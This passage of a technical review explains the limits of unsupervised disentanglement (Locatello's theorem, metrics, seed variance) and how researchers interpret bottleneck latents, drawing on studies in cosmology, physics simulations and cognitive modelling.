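Locatello and colleagues proved a more general limit. Take any set of two or more independent factors. There are infinitely many ways to transform them into new variables that have exactly the same distribution, although every new variable depends on every original factor. The proof constructs such a transformation in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which is uniformly distributed.
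2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate these values so that each new value depends on all the old ones.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1.

If garden size and age are the true factors, a house of median age with a garden larger than 84% of the others has Gaussian values of 1 for garden size and 0 for age. A 45° rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, which puts the house at the 76th percentile on both new variables. Across all houses, the new variables are independent and have the same distribution as the old ones, but enlarging the garden changes both.

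Either pair of variables could describe exactly the same collection of photographs, so a method that uses only the photographs cannot determine which pair is the true one. If it recovers garden size and age, it would be wrong if the other pair were the real cause. According to Locatello and colleagues, researchers who study how to separate mixed signals had known of similar results since 1999.

The theorem covers arbitrary data and arbitrary methods, and the paper that proves it stresses that learning separate factors may still be possible in practice. This requires an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and data with the structure that this preference favours. Independent noise creates such a preference. Separating the factors is easier if they differ in importance and affect the output in sufficiently different ways.

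### How researchers measure disentanglement

Locatello and colleagues compared six measures, all of which require the true factors:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | How accurately a linear classifier can tell which factor the researchers held fixed, from differences between the latents |
| FactorVAE score | The same test, but the guess depends on which latent varies least |
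| Mutual information gap | For each factor, its mutual information with the most informative latent minus that with the runner-up, as a share of the factor's total uncertainty |
| SAP score | For each factor, the gap in prediction error between the two latents that predict it best |
| Modularity | How close each latent comes to sharing information with only one factor |
| DCI disentanglement | How strongly each latent's usefulness for predicting the factors is concentrated on one of them |

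Some of these metrics measure whether each factor is encoded in only one latent, while others measure whether each latent encodes only one factor. For example, if two latents both encode garden size and nothing else, modularity is perfect but the mutual information gap for garden size is close to zero. If one latent encodes both garden size and age, the gap can be large for each, even though nobody could tell the two factors apart by reading that latent.

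In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, all the measures except modularity tended to rise and fall together, strongly on some datasets and mildly on others. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, warns that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. Anyone who claims that a network is disentangled therefore needs to specify the measure.

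### Twelve thousand networks

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 autoencoders, each with ten latents, to see how much the choice of method matters. They used six methods, including β-VAE and two that penalise total correlation separately, and tried six penalty strengths for each. They trained every combination of method and strength on each of seven image datasets with 50 random seeds, which fix the network's starting weights and the other random choices in training.

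On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and no method was consistently best. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, runs at poor settings often scored higher than runs at good ones.

Researchers could not reliably identify the lucky runs from the reconstruction error, the KL penalty or any other score that can be computed without labels. Reusing settings that worked well for another dataset or measure did not help much either. Locatello and colleagues chose the best setting for one measure and dataset, then compared it with a randomly chosen network on a new seed. The chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the measure and dataset stayed the same, but in only 59.3% when the dataset changed and 54.9% when both changed, compared with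 about 50% expected by chance.

All of these networks reconstructed images, mostly simple synthetic ones, so the percentages may not hold for a network that predicts halo densities. The lesson about seeds probably still applies, because that network has the same noisy layer and the same rotation problem. If a paper shows one well-separated network, finding it may have taken many runs.

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) proposes a way to choose among trained networks without labels, by comparing the latents from different runs. It builds on the right-angle result of Rolínek and colleagues. If training aligns the latents with directions fixed by the data, two well-aligned runs should produce the same latents apart from their order and sign, while badly aligned runs can differ in many ways. Agreement between runs is good evidence that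 the data and the training method favour one solution. It doesn't show that the solution matches human concepts, because every run could produce the same blend of concepts.

### Ways around the theorem

The simplest remedy is to use labels. If a researcher has labels for garden size for even some of the houses, a rotated latent no longer fits as well as an aligned one. Weaker information may also be enough. Locatello and colleagues suggest using groups of examples that share a factor, time sequences, or a system that can act on its surroundings and observe what changes. For example, ten photographs of the same house on different days would show that the weather varies while the garden stays the same.

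Another approach is to restrict what counts as a factor. Simon and colleagues define factors as variables whose effects on the data are at right angles to one another, and add some smoothness conditions. They prove that if such factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, they can be recovered from the data alone, except for their order and scale. (With two Gaussian factors, the contours are circular again and the factors can be rotated freely.) Factors that depend on each other can also be recovered if every combination of their values can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible.

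They tested the proofs on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, training 720 reversible networks called normalizing flows. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors, even though training pushed their latents to be independent just as it does an autoencoder's. Adding a penalty when the latents' effects on the data were not at right angles often made recovery almost perfect, and it worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. This is strong evidence that independence alone does not separate factors.

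The theorem of Locatello and colleagues still holds. Simon and colleagues avoid it by assuming more about the data, but it is hard to know whether their assumption is true. In a photograph, for example, a taller house and a nearer camera both make the house fill more of the frame, so their effects on the pixels overlap, yet most people would call them different factors.

### What predicting a target changes

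The theory and experiments above concern networks that reconstruct their input. When a network predicts something else, a factor's importance depends on its effect on the target. Two factors that matter equally for reconstruction, and so could be mixed freely there, may separate if one affects the target more than the other. Factors that separate in reconstruction may also mix if they affect the target equally.

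The target can also be too simple to require several latents. If the estate agent's colleague only has to name a price, the agent does best to work out the price and pass on that one number. One open latent is then enough. Its meaning is clear, but it only repeats the prediction, so we learn nothing from it about gardens or roofs. The decoder needs several latents only if the answer has several parts that vary separately, as a halo's density profile does.

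Predicting a target doesn't solve the rotation problem, because the target is a label for the output, not for the individual latents. The encoder can mix two latents and the decoder can unmix them without changing the predictions. If the two factors affect the target equally, the penalty doesn't change either.

Researchers often rescale each output to have variance 1 when preparing the data, which can create this problem. In the two-output example, rescaling raises the second coefficient from 0.3 to 1, so both factors become equally important and nothing discourages the network from mixing them. The units of the outputs therefore affect both which latents close and whether the open ones separate the factors.

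### Tests on tabular data

Most of the evidence on disentanglement comes from images. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked whether the findings carry over to tables, such as income or credit records. They trained five kinds of variational autoencoder on four tables and on dSprites, with three seeds each, for 75 runs. To measure a latent's causal effect, they moved it across three standard deviations in either direction and recorded the average change in the decoder's outputs.

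For β-VAE with β = 4, the average effect of moving a latent was 0.133 on images but only 0.043 on tables. Pixels and table columns have different scales, so it is safer to compare each number with that of a standard variational autoencoder on the same kind of data. β-VAE's effect was 79% of the standard autoencoder's on images and 32% on tables. On a table of adult incomes, its effect was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the standard autoencoder, so moving any of β-VAE's latents did practically nothing.

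The most likely explanation is that β was too high for the tables and closed most of the latents. The reconstruction error of β-VAE was two to nearly three times that of the standard autoencoder on the tables, but only 6% higher on dSprites. Across all 75 runs, the causal effect fell as the error rose, with a correlation of −0.89. Roy and colleagues suggest that table columns repeat each other less than neighbouring pixels do, so compression discards more of what matters. The number of outputs may also matter, since a dSprites image has 4,096 pixels and the tables have roughly 11 to 100 columns. If the loss adds up the errors over all outputs, a latent that affects many pixels can reduce the error enough to outweigh a penalty that would close a latent affecting only a few columns. The study tried only one value of β, so we don't know how well β-VAE would do on tables with a suitable one.

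The study also shows that a disentanglement score can mislead. Its modularity score measures whether each latent responds to a single group of columns, such as those about education. On tables, β-VAE had the highest modularity of the five methods (0.132), even though its latents had the weakest effects. The score ignores the size of the responses, so a nearly closed latent can still score highly. β-VAE's result also contradicts the paper's conclusion that it did worst on tables by every measure. Averaged over all methods, modularity was 0.092 on tables and 0.125 on images, which is about a quarter lower on tables, while the abstract reports a gap of half. Randomly chosen groups of columns still scored 0.080, compared with 0.099 for meaningful groups, so most of the score did not depend on the groups being meaningful.

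The standard measures require the true factors, which nobody knows for most real tables. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) proposes measures that don't require them. For one measure, the researchers vary a single latent, hold the others fixed and record how much each output column changes, which gives a grid of latents against columns. For another, they build a similar grid by regression. They train the network several times and, because latent 1 in one run may correspond to latent 4 in the next, match the latents across runs before combining the grids. They then summarise how distinct the latents' patterns are with a single number, the latent space separation index.

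Lang and colleagues tried these tools on seven tabular and image datasets and compared their own autoencoder with five others. They report that the index agrees well with the standard measures where the true factors are known. Repeating the training also directly addresses the problem of random seeds. But the index measures separation between groups of columns. If one latent changes income, education and house size while another changes only age, the model can score well, but a person still has to decide whether the first latent is "wealth", "social class" or nothing in particular.

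## How do researchers read the layer after training?

Researchers count the open latents, check that they are independent, vary them one at a time and measure how much information each shares with quantities they already understand. Some then look for a formula that reproduces a latent, or alter a latent to test its role. Cosmologists have taken most of these steps with one design, the interpretable variational encoder, which Lucie-Smith and colleagues built and named for the halo network described earlier. Its decoder receives the latents and a query, which in the halo network is a distance.

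### Counting the latents

A researcher can give the network spare latents and see which ones the penalty stops from carrying information, or train several networks with different numbers of latents and find when adding more stops improving the predictions. Lucie-Smith, Despali and Springel (2024), in *A deep learning model for the density profiles of subhaloes in IllustrisTNG*, did both for subhaloes, which are small haloes that orbit inside larger ones. They trained networks with two, three, four and five latents, setting β to 10⁻⁸ so that the penalty had almost no effect, and found that accuracy stopped improving at three. They then raised β to separate the latents, and trained a four-latent network as a check. Its fourth latent shared only about 10⁻⁴ nats of information with the density profile, a hundredth to a thousandth of what the others shared.

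The number of latents needed can depend on what the network is asked to predict. By convention, a halo ends at the radius within which its average density is 200 times that of the universe as a whole. In the 2022 halo-profile study, the network needed two latents for predictions within that radius and three when the researchers extended the predictions to twice that radius.

The number of latents needed can also depend on the accuracy required. Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict the number of haloes of each mass (the halo mass function). They generated their data by varying seven properties of the universe, so they expected to need at most seven latents. Three did as well as seven, with errors within 0.25%, while the two most important latents alone gave errors of about 0.5%. The halo counts came from Aemulus, an emulator that quickly approximates the results of large simulations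 and is accurate to slightly better than 1%. Two latents would therefore have been enough for someone who needed only the emulator's accuracy.

The number of latents in use shows how many variables the decoder needs for a particular dataset, target and accuracy, which may differ from the number of causes in the world. Two causes that always change the output in the same way fit into one latent, and a cause that never varies in the data needs none.

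### Checking that the latents are independent

Since the KL penalty does not guarantee independent latents, researchers measure the mutual information between every pair. This requires estimating the pair's joint distribution. In the halo-profile study, researchers drew one random value per halo from each latent's Gaussian and smoothed the resulting points into a continuous distribution. They repeated the calculation with three smoothing widths to check that the width didn't affect the result. Later studies mostly use GMM-MI, a program that fits a sum of Gaussians to the points and resamples them to estimate the error in the mutual information.

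Mutual information is hard to picture, but for two Gaussian variables it has a simple relation to the ordinary correlation coefficient ρ:

mutual information = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

| Mutual information (nats) | Equivalent correlation | Where a value of about this size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | Threshold for independence in the subhalo study |
| 0.002 | 0.06 | Upper limit between latents for the halo mass function |
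| 0.01 | 0.14 | Between latents in the halo-profile study |
| 2.07 | 0.99 | Between one halo-profile latent and the halo's mass |

The studies have no common threshold. *ΛCDM and early dark energy in latent space* (2025), which applies the approach to the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, accepts about 0.01 nats, a hundred times the limit in the subhalo study. A relative standard is more useful. Guo and colleagues required the latents to share less information with one another than their weakest latent shared with the halo counts. Their first attempt failed this test, and they passed only after lowering β more slowly during training. The check is worthwhile because, with too small a β, none of their latents showed the clear pattern that later helped them name one of them.

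Testing latents in pairs can miss dependence among three or more. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Independent latents also need not be meaningful, so *One latent to fit them all* (2025), a study of how processes in galaxies rearrange the matter around them, sets two separate goals, that the latents be statistically independent and that each capture the pattern of a distinct physical mechanism.

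### Varying one latent at a time

In a latent traversal, the researcher changes one latent, holds the others fixed and plots what the decoder predicts. Lucie-Smith and colleagues did this for the halo network that covered the wider range of distances, and labelled its three latents A, B and C. Changing A moved the whole density profile up or down. Changing C made the profile steeper or shallower inside the halo's edge, and changing B altered its shape further out.

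B is the latent that the wider range adds, since the network for the inner region had only the equivalents of A and C. Matter that falls towards a halo passes through it, swings out on the far side and turns back. The farthest point of this first orbit is the splashback radius, and it marks the transition between matter already in orbit and matter still falling in. Lucie-Smith and colleagues concluded that B describes this outer, infalling material. The network had found the feature from a single snapshot of the density, with no information about how anything was moving. (One sentence in the paper credits C instead, but its plots and captions clearly assign the outer profile to B. The slip is easy to make, because a network restricted to two latents kept A and B, so C is the one that appears when a third latent is added.)

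A traversal shows how changing a latent affects the decoder's output, so the effect is causal, but only within the network. It can't show which property of the input sets the latent's value. The result can also depend on the values at which the researcher holds the other latents. In the subhalo study, changing the inner-shape latent tilted the profile around a pivot point whose position depended on the other latents' values.

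If two latents always rise together in the data, moving one alone gives the decoder a combination that never occurred in training, and the resulting curve may be meaningless. This is one reason to check that the latents are independent before varying them one at a time. Guo and colleagues moved each latent up to three standard deviations in either direction, a range that covers nearly all of their examples. They warn that the plots somewhat understate each latent's effect because the other two stay fixed.

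### Comparing latents with known quantities

To find out what a latent represents, researchers measure its mutual information with quantities they can calculate for each example. Unlike the correlation coefficient, mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships. It doesn't depend on the latent's sign or scale, which is convenient because training sets both arbitrarily.

Lucie-Smith and colleagues first measured how much information each latent shared with the true density at every distance from the halo's centre. Latent A shared the most at about 0.3 times the radius of the halo's edge, and much less further out. This is consistent with the traversal, in which A shifted the profile equally everywhere, because the shared information also depends on how much the density varies for other reasons. In the outskirts of haloes, infalling matter causes most of the variation, so A explains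 less of it.

They then compared the latents with the two parameters of the Navarro–Frenk–White profile, the standard formula for a halo's density. Latent A shared a great deal of information with the halo's radius. Latent C shared some with the other parameter, concentration, which describes how tightly matter gathers towards the centre. Most of the information in latent B was absent from both parameters, as one would expect if B describes a region that the formula doesn't fit well.

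The traversals and these comparisons suggested that B was related to infalling matter, but neither used data on how haloes had grown. In *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen (2024) tested the idea by following each halo's mass back through 91 simulation snapshots and measuring how much information each latent shared with that history. The networks had been trained on the final snapshot alone.

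The outer latent shared information with a halo's rate of growth over roughly the last five billion years. Matter takes about that long to cross a halo, so the latent seems to describe material that arrived too recently to settle. The growth rate was not used to train the network, so this result is good evidence for the earlier interpretation.

The inner-shape latent was less simple. It shared the most information with how much of its mass a halo had already gathered nearly eight billion years ago, but also some with the halo's later growth rate. The latent was informative about the density at two places, near the centre and just inside the edge. The researchers suspected that each place reflected a different part of the halo's history, so they compared the densities directly with the growth records. The density near the centre shared information with the early build-up of mass and almost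 none with the later growth rate, while the density near the edge shared information mainly with the later growth rate. A latent with a simple effect on the output can therefore still reflect two different periods in a halo's past.

Two quantities can share information without one causing the other. The final density can't cause early growth, but a third factor, such as a crowded neighbourhood, might influence both. Researchers can also only test the quantities they think of.

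In the subhalo study, one latent matched none of them. It controlled the shape of the outer profile, and its mutual information with the subhalo's mass rose sharply after the time when, on average, subhaloes fell into their host haloes. This suggested tidal stripping, in which the host's gravity pulls matter off a subhalo's outer parts. But when Lucie-Smith and colleagues plotted the latent against the standard measure of stripping, the points scattered widely. The subhalo's mass when it fell in, its greatest mass and the times of both did not explain the scatter. They concluded that the latent combines several physical effects, so no single standard quantity matches it.

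A familiar quantity can also lack a latent of its own. Van den Bussche, Deger and colleagues (2026), in *pop-cosmos*, trained a β-VAE on the simulated spectra of 90,000 galaxies. The spectra came from a model with 16 physical parameters, which the network was not given. Five latents were enough to reconstruct the spectra with errors of at most about 2%. They corresponded to the mass of the stars, recent star formation, dust and two properties of the ionised gas. The age of the stars and their content of heavy elements, both standard ways to describe a galaxy, had no latents of their own. Both change the spectrum, but Van den Bussche and colleagues found their effects spread over the other latents.

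*OCCAMS* (2026), another study of the cosmic microwave background, condenses this kind of comparison into a score. The score is high when each cosmological parameter matches a single latent, and falls when information about a parameter is spread over several latents or no latent matches it. Two of the parameters, the strength of the ripples in the early universe and the amount of light that electrons later scattered, are hard to tell apart because changing either one makes most of the pattern in the sky stronger or weaker. Still, in every model tested, the latent matched to one of them had a normalised mutual information of at most 0.03 with the other. The paper cautions that such measures describe how interpretable the latents are, not how well the model fits real observations.

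Researchers can avoid naming latents after training by fixing their meaning in advance. *Uncovering Physical Drivers of Dark Matter Halo Structures with Auxiliary-Variable-Guided Generative Models* (2026) ties latents to a halo's mass and concentration during training, but this approach requires knowing which quantities the latents should represent. The outer-profile latent in the 2022 study was useful because the two standard parameters left out most of its information.

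### Conditional mutual information

Plain mutual information can miss a latent with a small effect because the larger effects of the other latents mask it. Conditional mutual information measures how much information two variables share once the values of other variables are known.

Suppose an output is the sum of three independent standard Gaussian latents, multiplied by 100, 10 and 1, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The third latent accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the output's variance, so its mutual information with the output is only 0.00005 nats, which no realistic estimate could distinguish from zero. But a researcher who knows the first two latents can subtract their contributions, leaving only the third latent plus the small error. Given the first two latents, the mutual information between the third latent and the output rises to 0.80 nats.

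The three latents in Guo and colleagues' model have effects of about these relative sizes. The plain mutual information between the weakest latent and the halo counts was close to zero at every mass. Conditioning on the other two latents raised it clearly above zero, except for dips at the two masses where the latent had no effect in the traversal.

Conditioning on another variable can raise or lower a latent's mutual information. The conditional value is lower when the latent repeats information that the other variable already provides. Comparing the conditional and unconditional values therefore shows whether the variables overlap or complement each other.

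### How the three latents got their names

The names that Guo and colleagues chose come from the theory of how haloes form. Haloes grow where the early universe was slightly denser than average. Let σ be the typical variation in density between regions that contain a given mass. The number of haloes of that mass is then proportional to

matter density × slope of σ with mass × f(σ)

Here the function f converts the size of the variations into haloes. Cosmologists could measure f once and use it everywhere if it were the same in every possible universe, a property they call universality, but this holds only approximately. Formulas that assume universality are accurate to a few per cent, whereas coming surveys of the sky need predictions accurate to about 1%. Guo and colleagues wanted to know why f varied in their data by up to about 2% between universes with different properties.

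They compared each latent with the halo counts and also with f itself:

| Latent | What changes in the traversal | Information about the halo counts | Information about f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Mainly the number of the heaviest haloes | Up to 4.6 nats | Less than 0.2 nats |
| Mapping | Mainly the number of lighter haloes | About 2 nats, for the lightest haloes | 0.4 nats, for the heaviest haloes |
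| Non-universal | The curvature of the mass function in between | Near zero unless conditioned on the others | The most of the three, especially for lighter haloes |

The universal latent has the largest effect on the counts but carries almost no information about f, so it describes the part that a universal formula could capture. The mapping latent resembles the factors in the expression above that multiply f to map it onto the halo counts. The third latent barely affects the counts but carries the most information about the variation in f.

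To explain this variation, the researchers compared the third latent with a list of candidate quantities. The best match was how much cosmic structure had grown by about 1.5 billion years ago, relative to today. The number of types of neutrino, low-mass particles that affected the early expansion of the universe, contributed less. After conditioning on both quantities and the other latents, the researchers found almost no remaining information about f in the third latent.

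As a control, they also trained a second network on halo counts from a formula in which f is universal by construction. This network's latents contained only a small fraction of the information about recent growth and neutrinos, which makes it much less likely that the third latent merely picked up a side effect of training.

The third latent may still partly describe a property of the emulator. It improves the predictions by less than the emulator's own error, and the researchers found a mistake in how Aemulus handles some types of dark energy. They expect the mistake to matter little, because it mostly affects heavy haloes, while recent growth mostly affects f for lighter ones. Training the same network directly on simulations would be a more convincing test, which they suggest as future work.

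### Finding a formula

A formula says more than a list of related quantities, because anyone can calculate it without the network. Guo and colleagues found that the universal latent closely follows

Ω_m^0.46 × σ₈

where Ω_m is the share of matter in the universe's energy and σ₈ is the strength of density variations at a standard scale. Cosmologists already use almost the same combination, with an exponent of 0.5, to summarise what counts of galaxy clusters reveal. For the mapping latent, the best match was Ω_m^0.35 times the slope of σ for the lightest haloes, with some remaining scatter that depended on the number of neutrino types.

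To check the formulas, the researchers put each one in place of its latent and recalculated the mutual information with the network's input, the growth of structure and the halo counts. The curves nearly matched those of the latents (for the mapping latent, after conditioning on the number of neutrino types). The researchers could also explain the exponents. The matter share was higher in the past, and Ω_m^0.46 is approximately its value when the haloes that the universal latent describes best had gathered half their mass. The same argument gives an exponent of 0.35 for the lightest haloes. This explanation supports the formulas better than a close fit alone, although such an argument is easier to find when the exponent is already known.

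Symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, could probably have removed the remaining scatter in the mapping latent. Guo and colleagues decided against it because they wanted only combinations with a physical meaning. A more exact formula that nobody can explain may be no easier to understand than the latent. Many formulas can also fit a latent equally well over a limited range of data and then diverge outside it.

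### Altering a latent or the input

If a latent represents infalling matter, it should behave accordingly when researchers intervene. They can intervene in two ways, each of which tests a different half of the network.

Researchers can test how the decoder uses a latent by changing the latent's value. Traversals are the simplest way to do this. In a stricter test, a researcher replaces a latent's value in one example with its value from another, or with its average, and measures which parts of the prediction get worse. If the outer-profile latent controls the outer profile, as its name implies, replacing its value should make the predicted densities less accurate mainly in the outskirts.

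Researchers can test the encoder by changing its input. For example, they could rerun a simulation so that a halo gains more mass in its last few billion years but is otherwise as similar as possible, then feed the result to the network. The outer latent should change and the others should stay nearly the same. This would be stronger evidence than mutual information, which only measures how much quantities vary together in the data.

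Neither the 2022 halo-profile study nor Guo and colleagues did any interventions other than traversals. They therefore have experimental evidence about the decoder but only observational evidence about what sets each latent's value. The control with a universal formula comes closest to an experiment on what sets those values, but it involved training a new network rather than intervening in the original one.

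### What the encoder and decoder still hide

These steps concern only the few numbers in the middle of the network, and the encoder and decoder stay opaque. In Guo and colleagues' network, the encoder and decoder each have six layers of 512 units, and so more than a million weights, while the bottleneck has three latents.

The decoder is easier to understand than the encoder. The decoder's only inputs are three latents and a halo mass, so a person can chart its behaviour almost completely without understanding its weights. This isn't possible for the encoder of the halo-profile network, because its inputs can be combined in millions of ways.

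A latent's name describes what it matches in the data, which may differ from what the encoder computes. Guo and colleagues' third latent matches the recent growth of structure, but their main network received no growth data. Its input was the power spectrum, which describes how strongly matter clumps at each length scale today. Adding the growth history to the input did not improve the predictions. In their data, the same few properties of the universe determine both clumping and growth, so the encoder can extract the relevant information about growth from the power spectrum.

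Other researchers had already simulated universes with the same power spectrum but different growth histories, and these contained different numbers of haloes. A network that receives only the power spectrum has to predict the same number for all of them. Guo and colleagues point this out and argue that such universes lie outside the realistic range they wanted to study. "Recent growth" is a good name for the latent within that range, but it would be wrong outside it, because the latent would still follow the clumping that the power spectrum measures, regardless of growth history.

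## Does the layer find the right variables when they are known in advance?

Researchers have tested the layer on pendulums, planets and artificial learners whose variables they already knew. The trained networks usually needed as many latents as there were true variables, but the latents did not always separate those variables. Most of the data were simulated, and in several tests the researchers built some knowledge of the answer into the network, so the results are weaker evidence for cases where the variables are unknown.

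### A simulated pendulum and two planets

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* tests SciNet, the network whose decoder receives a question along with the latents, on four simulated systems. In the simplest, a damped pendulum, two numbers varied between examples. The spring constant sets how fast the pendulum swings, and the damping factor sets how quickly the swings die away. The encoder received 50 positions from the first five seconds, and the decoder had to give the position at any requested time up to ten seconds.

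SciNet had three latents for this task. After training on 95,000 examples, one latent varied almost linearly with the damping factor and hardly at all with the spring constant. Another did the reverse, and the third stayed close to zero. The typical prediction error was below 2% of the first swing.

The layer clearly finds the right variables here, although this is expected given the earlier argument about unequal factors. A rough calculation from the equation of motion suggests that varying the spring constant over its range changes the later positions three to four times as much as varying the damping factor. The spring constant also shifts the timing of the swings, while the damping factor changes their height. The researchers sampled the two parameters independently and left systems with correlated parameters for later work.

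| System | What SciNet had to predict | Latents | β | What the latents stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | Its position at a later time | 3 | 0.001 | Damping factor, spring constant, nothing |
| Two colliding particles | The position of one of them after the collision | 1 | 0 | Total angular momentum |
| One or two qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) | The probability of a measurement result | 0 to 5, or 0 to 9 | 0.0001 | The full state, once there were 2 or 6 latents |
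| The Sun and Mars seen from Earth | Their positions in the following weeks | 2 | 0.001 to 0.1 | Two mixtures of the planets' angles around the Sun |

The collision result is no evidence for the KL penalty, because β was 0. With only one latent there was also nothing to separate.

In the best-known example, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them week by week. The researchers required each latent to change by the same amount every week, with that amount chosen in training. The direction of Mars as seen from Earth breaks this rule, because Mars appears to speed up, slow down and sometimes move backwards. The simulation used circular orbits, in which Earth and Mars move around the Sun at constant speed, so their angles measured from the Sun follow the rule. SciNet stored these angles, and its typical error was below 0.4% of a full circle.

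In the 2020 commentary *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, Krenn wrote that SciNet had "switched from a geocentric to a heliocentric worldview". That is a fair description of the two latents together, but each one stored a mixture of Earth's and Mars's angles. The restriction can't separate the angles because mixtures of them can also advance steadily. Earth advances by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°, so their sum advances by a steady 10.6° and their difference by a steady 3.2°. The result also depends heavily on the restriction, which the researchers chose because physicists usually prefer variables that change in a simple way.

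SciNet found the right number of variables for the qubits. The prediction error dropped once there were two latents for one qubit and six for two, as quantum theory implies. When the input measurements left out part of the state, the error stayed high however many latents the network had, a correct sign that information was missing. But the researchers report that the latents were hard to interpret, because describing a qubit with two numbers requires an angle that runs all the way round a circle. Angles of 359° and 1° are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers, and a network whose output varies continuously can only approximate the jump between them.

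They trained each qubit network three times and kept the most accurate run. They say SciNet worked on every system they tried, so they did not leave out failures when choosing the four examples.

### A real pendulum on video

*Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional experimental data* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) moves from simulated positions to video of a real pendulum. The data were 1,200 one-second recordings of a swinging rod, which sometimes went all the way round. Each frame had 784 pixels. The rod's state at any moment consists of its angle and angular velocity, and the set of all possible states is called its phase space.

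The encoder took two successive frames and produced a Gaussian for each latent. A second network then predicted how the latents would change by the next frame. Training, which involved no pixel reconstruction, favoured predictions that matched the true next state better than they matched the other next states in the batch.

The loss included only a weak KL penalty. Martini and colleagues follow Tishby and colleagues in multiplying the prediction term by β instead of the penalty, and they set β to 100. This is equivalent to a penalty weight of 0.01 in the convention used earlier for the loss. Martini and colleagues report that the small number of latents did most of the compressing, so the experiment mainly tests a narrow layer with noise.

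To find the number of latents, they trained networks of different widths and estimated the mutual information between successive states, which stopped rising at two latents, the correct number. They found the same way that the encoder needed two frames, which makes sense because a single frame shows where the rod is but not how fast it is moving.

In a plot of the two latents against each other, the rod's angle varied around a central hole and its angular velocity increased with distance from the centre. This is the textbook phase space drawn in polar form, though the plot can come out rotated or mirrored. Neither latent is the angle or the velocity. As with the qubits, one continuous latent cannot represent a full circle, so the network used both to represent the angle. A person who looked at either latent alone would probably not recognise what it represents.

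The comparison with the truth did not rest only on a plot. Martini and colleagues froze the encoder and trained small probe networks to read the measured angle from the latents. The errors below come from ten training runs, all read with the same kind of probe:

| Latents available | Error in the best run | Average error | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28° | 13.5° | 16.1° |
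| 8 | 0.20° | 0.23° | 0.03° |

With two latents, the average is almost fifty times the best result, so some runs must have failed badly. The main results come from the run with the highest mutual information on test videos. This is a reasonable way to choose a run because it doesn't use the true angle, so it would also work for an unknown system. But someone who trained only one two-latent network could easily get a bad one.

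Eight latents made training reliable, but they are much harder to interpret. Two of the three methods for estimating how many dimensions the states occupied gave about two, so the extra latents did not add spurious variables. However, the states lay on a curved surface inside the eight-dimensional space, and plotting the two directions of greatest variation did not show the correct phase space.

Martini and colleagues point out that their method does not single out one pair of coordinates, which is the limit the impossibility theorem describes, so the probes could confirm the result only because somebody had measured the angle. For an unknown system, they suggest checking forecasts under new conditions or looking for simple equations that describe the latents. They deliberately chose an easy case, with clean video and no chaotic motion.

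### A network that models behaviour

Scientists who study behaviour want to know what an animal remembers and how each new experience changes that memory. A cognitive model describes this with a few variables and a rule for updating each one. Researchers usually write such models by hand, but in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) designed a network that learns them from records of choices. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time and passes some numbers from each step to the next.

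Their main task was the two-armed bandit. On every trial an animal chooses left or right and either gets a reward or doesn't, while the chance of a reward on each side slowly drifts. The network has five latents, and a trial runs as follows:

1. Each latent's value from the previous trial passes through a noisy bottleneck.
2. Each latent has its own small update network. This can receive the latest choice, the latest reward and the values of all five latents, but each of these seven inputs passes through a further bottleneck.
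3. The update network outputs a weight w and a target u, and the latent's new value is (1 − w) × old value + w × u.
4. Another small network predicts the next choice from the latents.

The network has 5 bottlenecks on the latents, which limit what it remembers, and 35 on the inputs, which limit what each update rule can depend on. The loss includes the sum of the KL penalties over all bottlenecks and trials, multiplied by β. Training gives each bottleneck one multiplier for the incoming value and one noise level, both of which stay the same for every input. A bottleneck is closed when its multiplier is 0 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1.

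### Recovering the rules of artificial learners

Before applying the network to animals' choices, Miller and colleagues tested it on choices made by computer programs. One program used Q-learning, a standard learning rule. For each option, it kept a running average of the rewards that followed that option, called the action value, and it was more likely to choose the option with the higher value. The program played 1,000 sessions of 500 trials each, and the network then learned to predict its choices.

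Two of the five latents opened, and the other three stayed near zero on every trial. Over a session, the open latents rose and fell much like the two action values, but were centred on 0 instead of 0.5.

Similar curves do not prove that the rules are the same, so the researchers also plotted the update rules. Each plot shows a latent's new value against its old value for one kind of trial. With the program's learning rate of 0.3, the true rules are:

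| Trial | New value of left | New value of right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, no reward | 0.7 × old value | Unchanged |
| Left, reward | 0.7 × old value + 0.3 | Unchanged |
| Right, no reward | Unchanged | 0.7 × old value |
| Right, reward | Unchanged | 0.7 × old value + 0.3 |

In such a plot, values that stay unchanged lie along the diagonal, where new and old values are equal. The other rules give flatter lines. The line for rewarded trials meets the diagonal at 1, the value the average approaches if every choice is rewarded, and the line for unrewarded trials meets it at 0. The network's plots had the same pattern, allowing for the shifted scale. In particular, each latent changed only after choices of one side.

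A KL penalty on the latents alone does not separate equally important factors such as the two action values, but the bottlenecks on the update rules can. Suppose one latent held the sum of the two values and the other held their difference. A left choice changes only the left value, which is half the sum plus half the difference, so neither latent could be updated without the other's value. Each update rule would need three inputs (choice, reward and the other latent) instead of two, so six input bottlenecks would be open rather than four, and the penalty would be higher.

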